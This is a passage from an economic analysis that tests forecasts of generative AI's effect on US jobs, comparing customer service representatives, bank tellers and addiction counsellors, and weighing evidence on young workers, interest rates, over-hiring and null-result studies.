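| Bank tellers | 352,440 (May 2022) | 339,200 (2025) | −4% | −1.3% |
| Mental health and addiction counsellors | 449,800 (2023) | 483,500 (2024) | +7% | −0.5% |

The full forecast got the order right, while the two simpler rankings wrongly put counsellors ahead of tellers. A random order of three occupations would be right one time in six. As with the writers, the sizes of the changes are harder to compare, because factors other than AI also affect the counts.

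### Customer service representatives

Nearly all of the fall in customer service employment came in a single year. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series from the monthly household survey, shows 2,157,000 full-time representatives in 2023 and 1,936,000 in 2024, then almost no change in 2025. The 2021 figure, 1,863,000, was lower than the latest one. If employers had hired too many agents after the pandemic and cut back in 2024, the numbers would look much the same even without chatbots.

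The survey of employers pools three years of answers, so it shows the decline later. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, it counted 2,858,710 customer service representatives. The Daily Herald reports a loss of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 per cent, in the year to May 2025, leaving roughly 2.6 million.

The other exposed occupations did not lose jobs overall, as customer service did. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) describes 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI, which together had about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2 per cent in the same year, or about 20,000 jobs, while total US employment grew by 0.8 per cent. If customer service lost 130,000 jobs, the other 17 must have gained about 110,000 overall. Some of them also shrank, but the number of medical secretaries grew fast.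 Job openings fit the exposure scores better than employment did. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in the Daily Herald found that openings had dropped below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, and had fallen more gradually elsewhere.

There is good evidence that even an early AI model could save labour on a support desk. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large call centre that gave its agents an AI assistant in stages before ChatGPT came out. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 per cent. The most skilled agents did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

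A 15 per cent productivity gain cuts the labour per query by 13 per cent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). The forecast used a cut of 28 per cent at employers that adopt AI, based on AI halving the time for 56 per cent of the tasks. With the measured figure, the predicted loss for the occupation drops from 4.7 to 2.2 per cent. The measured figure is probably too low for 2026, because this assistant only suggested replies to a human agent and newer systems can answer customers without one.

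Klarna and Salesforce are the usual examples of actual cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was handling two thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells customer service software, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce moved some of the affected workers to other jobs.

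Both companies are large and highly digital and handle huge numbers of queries, which fits the pattern of past automation. But they are weak evidence for the rule, because Salesforce sells the kind of AI it credits with the cuts, and small firms that don't replace an agent who leaves rarely make the news. SIEPR also notes that some layoffs attributed to AI seem to free up cash for AI investment or undo pandemic over-hiring. Among companies that pay their bills through Ramp, the heaviest buyers of AI added customer service staff.

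Wages don't clearly predict where the cuts will fall either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for representatives to weaken most in retail, where customers can do more of the simple tasks themselves. On labour cost alone, insurers should automate first, because the Bureau reports that their representatives earn a median of $22.47 an hour, against $17.96 in retail and $17.68 at business support firms, a group that includes call centres. But the Bureau expects some companies to keep their own staff for complicated questions, such as whether a policy covers a claim, and some representatives in finance and insurance need a state licence. The Bureau's forecast is only a projection, and a count of past cuts by industry would be a much better test.

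Outsourcing is even harder to judge from US figures, because a job moved to Manila and a job taken over by a chatbot both appear as one fewer American agent. Klarna bought its customer service from outside suppliers, so any cuts there fell on other companies' employees, often in other countries. That fits the idea that a client can end a contract more easily than an employer can dismiss staff, but one company's example isn't enough to establish it.

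### Tellers and counsellors

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts the number of tellers at 339,200 in 2025. If the number had kept falling at its 2007–2022 rate, it would have been about 316,000. Teller employment therefore stayed above its earlier trend while generative AI spread. The Bureau projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035, but attributes it mostly to older technologies: cheque deposits by phone, video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches, and newer cash machines that can issue debit cards.

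The projected percentage fall for tellers is more than twice the 5 per cent projected for customer service representatives, which is the reverse of the forecast's order. Representatives are projected to lose far more jobs in absolute numbers, ranking third in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, where tellers rank eighth.

The stand-in exposure score of 0.16 for tellers was also too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use GPT-4's version of the 2023 ratings, list tellers among the jobs with relatively high exposure. If tellers had scored 0.56, like customer service representatives, all three rankings would have put them above counsellors. The full forecast therefore appeared to succeed with this pair in large part because its later steps offset a mistake in the first one.

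The number of counselling jobs is growing quickly. O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 449,800 jobs in 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Substance Abuse, Behavioral Disorder, and Mental Health Counselors* gives 483,500 in 2024, with 17 per cent growth projected over the following decade. Vacancies are also plentiful in Oregon, where employers posted 7,190 online advertisements for these counsellors in the year to June 2026, according to QualityInfo's *Strong Demand Projected for Mental Health Professionals in Oregon*. Mental health occupations made up about 4 per cent of the state's postings but only 1 per cent of its jobs. High turnover probably inflates their share of postings, since employers have to advertise again each time someone leaves.

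Rising demand could have produced this growth even without licensing, which every state requires for mental health counsellors. More people are seeking treatment, and courts increasingly order offenders to attend counselling. To separate the effects of licensing and demand, a forecaster could compare mental health counsellors with addiction counsellors outside private practice, whose licensing rules vary by state, but the published count combines the two groups.

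### Young workers in exposed jobs

Whole-occupation counts can hide losses among particular workers. The best-known evidence is the payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. In its November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations grew by 6 to 9 per cent between late 2022 and September 2025.

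The 16 per cent figure allows for shocks to firms, which could otherwise look like an effect of AI. For example, a software firm might cut its young staff in every job by a fifth because borrowing has become expensive, while a hospital expands by a tenth.

| | Exposed young staff | Less exposed young staff |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 80 → 64 | 20 → 16 |
| Hospital | 20 → 22 | 80 → 88 |
| Both | 100 → 86 | 100 → 104 |

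In total, exposed employment is 17 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in the other group (86 ÷ 104 = 0.83). AI caused none of this gap, and within each firm the two groups changed by the same percentage. The regression removes changes that affect all of a firm's exposure groups by the same proportion in a given month, so it would estimate an effect of zero here. If the software firm had cut exposed staff by 30 per cent and other staff by 10 per cent, a gap would remain after this adjustment.

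This method can't control for a shock that hits exposed occupations inside every firm. For example, if remote work made junior office staff harder to train, each firm might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI.

The result that controls for firms has also become less secure. For the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes. The simple comparison hardly changed, but the estimates with firm controls became more sensitive to such choices and less precise in some samples. The study now leads with the simple comparison, where the gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The 19 per cent figure isn't an update of the earlier 16 per cent estimate, which controlled for firms.

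### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The main objection is about the timing of the decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, point out that almost half of it had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot. They trace its start to several months before ChatGPT's release. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they blame the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022 and raised them by more than 5 percentage points in total.

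In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at about 18 points. But the sensitivity measure comes from earlier rate changes and doesn't distinguish workers by age, so it may miss what happened to junior office staff in 2022.

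The same reply concedes much of the point about timing. With controls for firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and the reply accepts that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Both the models and their use at work had advanced a good deal by 2024, so an effect of AI is more plausible from then on.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) finds a similar pattern in US government administrative records on workers aged 22 to 24. In the most exposed fifth of industry-and-state groups, their employment fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Unlike the payroll study with firm controls, the paper finds that hiring dropped straight after the release, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI needed time to spread.

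Pandemic over-hiring could also explain part of the gap. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom, returning the gap to its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. A simple correction should have stopped at the old level, so over-hiring is a poor explanation for most of the decline after 2022. A slow recovery from a downturn may be a better one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, cite their own earlier finding of similar relative declines after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI.

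Education is the hardest factor to separate from exposure. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, interest rates and remote work together, the gap shrinks to 8 points with a standard error of almost 6, so it could be zero. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. The divergence also appears in occupations with few graduates, where a fall in the quality of recent degrees can't explain it.

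The size of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers may be specific to ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap was not distinguishable from zero. Within professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where changes in the survey's weighting account for some of the difference.

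The evidence that most favours AI as the cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by whether Claude's users hand over whole tasks or work on them with the model. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 points for each standard deviation increase in hand-over use, and the link weakened with age. Collaborative use showed no such link. There is no obvious reason why an interest-rate shock would produce this difference. Still, Claude's users are not typical workers, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists studies with conflicting results. One, from Denmark, found the same pattern by age but no relation to whether employers encouraged AI use.

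AI probably accounts for some of the gap that has opened since 2024, but little of the fall in 2022 and early 2023. Nobody yet knows what share of the 19 per cent is due to AI.

### Why hiring falls first

An employer that needs fewer people can usually wait for some to leave, which is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing them. Suppose a company has 1,000 young and 1,000 experienced workers in exposed jobs. Each year 40 per cent of the young workers leave or age out of the group, and 10 per cent of the experienced ones leave. The company has always replaced all of them, but now cuts hiring by a fifth in both groups.

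| Year | Young workers | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 920 | 980 |
| 2 | 872 | 962 |
| 3 | 843 | 946 |

After three years the young group has shrunk by 16 per cent and the experienced group by 5 per cent, although the company treated both groups identically and dismissed nobody. A larger fall among young workers therefore does not by itself show that AI replaces beginners.

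The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) makes the case for a general slowdown in the United States, where employers have been hiring and firing less. In Canada, weak hiring accounted for more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment, according to *The Weakest Link*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young Americans with and without degrees, though those without degrees do work that is much less exposed to AI. This evidence supports a general slowdown but doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on exposed jobs, which the comparison between occupations tries to isolate.

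A general slowdown could produce even that gap, because exposed jobs more often require a degree and so hire more of their new workers at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar divergence at ages 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree. They also cite a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. In their own data, however, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

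The example also explains why Tucker found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. In the first year after the cut, new recruits fall from 40 to 32 per cent of the young group. Recruitment is still 320 a year in the fourth year, but that is now 38 per cent of the group because the group is smaller. The rate in Tucker's data likewise recovered because employment had shrunk, so the recovery did not mean the problem was over.

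Employers can also change what they hire people to do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, rated the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The share of advertised tasks that AI could speed up was lower from late 2023 than before. About 52 per cent of that decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, 39 per cent from changes in the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from a combination of the two. An exposure score fixed in 2023 does not account for any of the changes in tasks within jobs.

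The effect on young workers makes little difference to a forecast of whole occupations, because they made up only 7.4 per cent of employment in the Stanford lab's sample. If exposed occupations lost 19 per cent of their young workers and no others, their total employment would fall by only about 1.4 per cent. How fast the loss can then grow depends on staff turnover. The Bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, all to replace people who leave the occupation. Those openings equal 11 per cent of the workforce, so employers could have made the whole 8 per cent cut since 2022 without dismissing anyone. For tellers, replacement openings equal 8 per cent of the workforce a year.

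### What studies that find no effect can rule out

Several studies have found no clear link between exposure and total employment. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. These results are reassuring only if the studies could have detected an effect of a realistic size.

Meng and Chen calculate how much employment would fall if employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved by AI, which they call full conversion. From late 2024 to mid-2026, US workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 per cent of their hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours, or about 0.36 hours for each hour of use. Under full conversion, employment would therefore fall by roughly 0.36 per cent for each percentage point of hours that workers spend using AI.

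They then re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using the monthly household survey. In simplified form:

1. The estimates imply that workers in the exposed occupations used AI for about 12.8 points more of their hours than workers in the comparison group.
2. Full conversion would therefore cut exposed employment by about 0.36 × 12.8 = 4.6 per cent relative to the comparison group.
3. The measured change was a rise of 1.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 per cent.
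4. The largest response that the data allow is 5.0 ÷ 12.8 = 0.39, which is above 0.36.

The study's interval excludes a relative fall of 10 per cent but includes one of 4.6 per cent, the fall that would be expected if employers had converted every hour AI saved into lost jobs.

The margin is small, and the calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI use seems to rise only about a quarter as fast. If so, full conversion would cut exposed employment by only about 1 per cent, and the survey would almost certainly miss it. Meng and Chen also chose several of their methods after seeing the results. One version of the test appeared to exclude full conversion when they ran 499 random simulations, but did not when they ran nearly two million.

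In a separate test on the employer survey, the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 per cent before the result could exclude full conversion, which would take four to eight times as many observations in a simple random sample. Finding no effect on whole occupations is therefore compatible with a real loss among young workers, and it is weak evidence against the forecast's predictions of 1 to 5 per cent.

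### Judging the predictors

Exposure predicted the changes reasonably well once tellers had a sensible score, since the two more exposed occupations shrank and the less exposed one grew. But a forecaster couldn't have used it to predict that customer service would lose so many jobs while the other flagged occupations gained some. Employment of customer service representatives fell 8 per cent, about as much as that of writers, who are much more exposed. Over-hiring may explain the difference.

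Labour cost did not correctly rank the three occupations by job losses. Counsellors earn the most and were the only ones to gain jobs, although their training and licences make this an unfair test of pay alone. The effect of labour cost within customer service can't yet be judged, because nobody has matched job cuts to wages by industry.

Employer size, volume and technology intensity can't be judged here either. Klarna and Salesforce fit the prediction, but a proper test requires the number of customer service agents at large and small firms before and after each firm adopted AI. Testing outsourcing requires the same figures from the countries where the call centres are.

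The growth in counselling is consistent with the idea that regulation protects jobs, but it doesn't really test that idea because demand was rising anyway. Similarly, the fall in customer support employment doesn't confirm the assumption that demand elasticity there is low. Employment would fall if cheaper answers brought in few extra questions, but also if employers were only correcting their earlier hiring. Counts of queries would help to decide between these explanations.

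The number of tellers fell less than half as fast as extrapolation from the earlier trend implied. Staff turnover, which the forecast left out, looks more useful because it shows how quickly an occupation can shrink without layoffs, though not which occupations will need fewer people.
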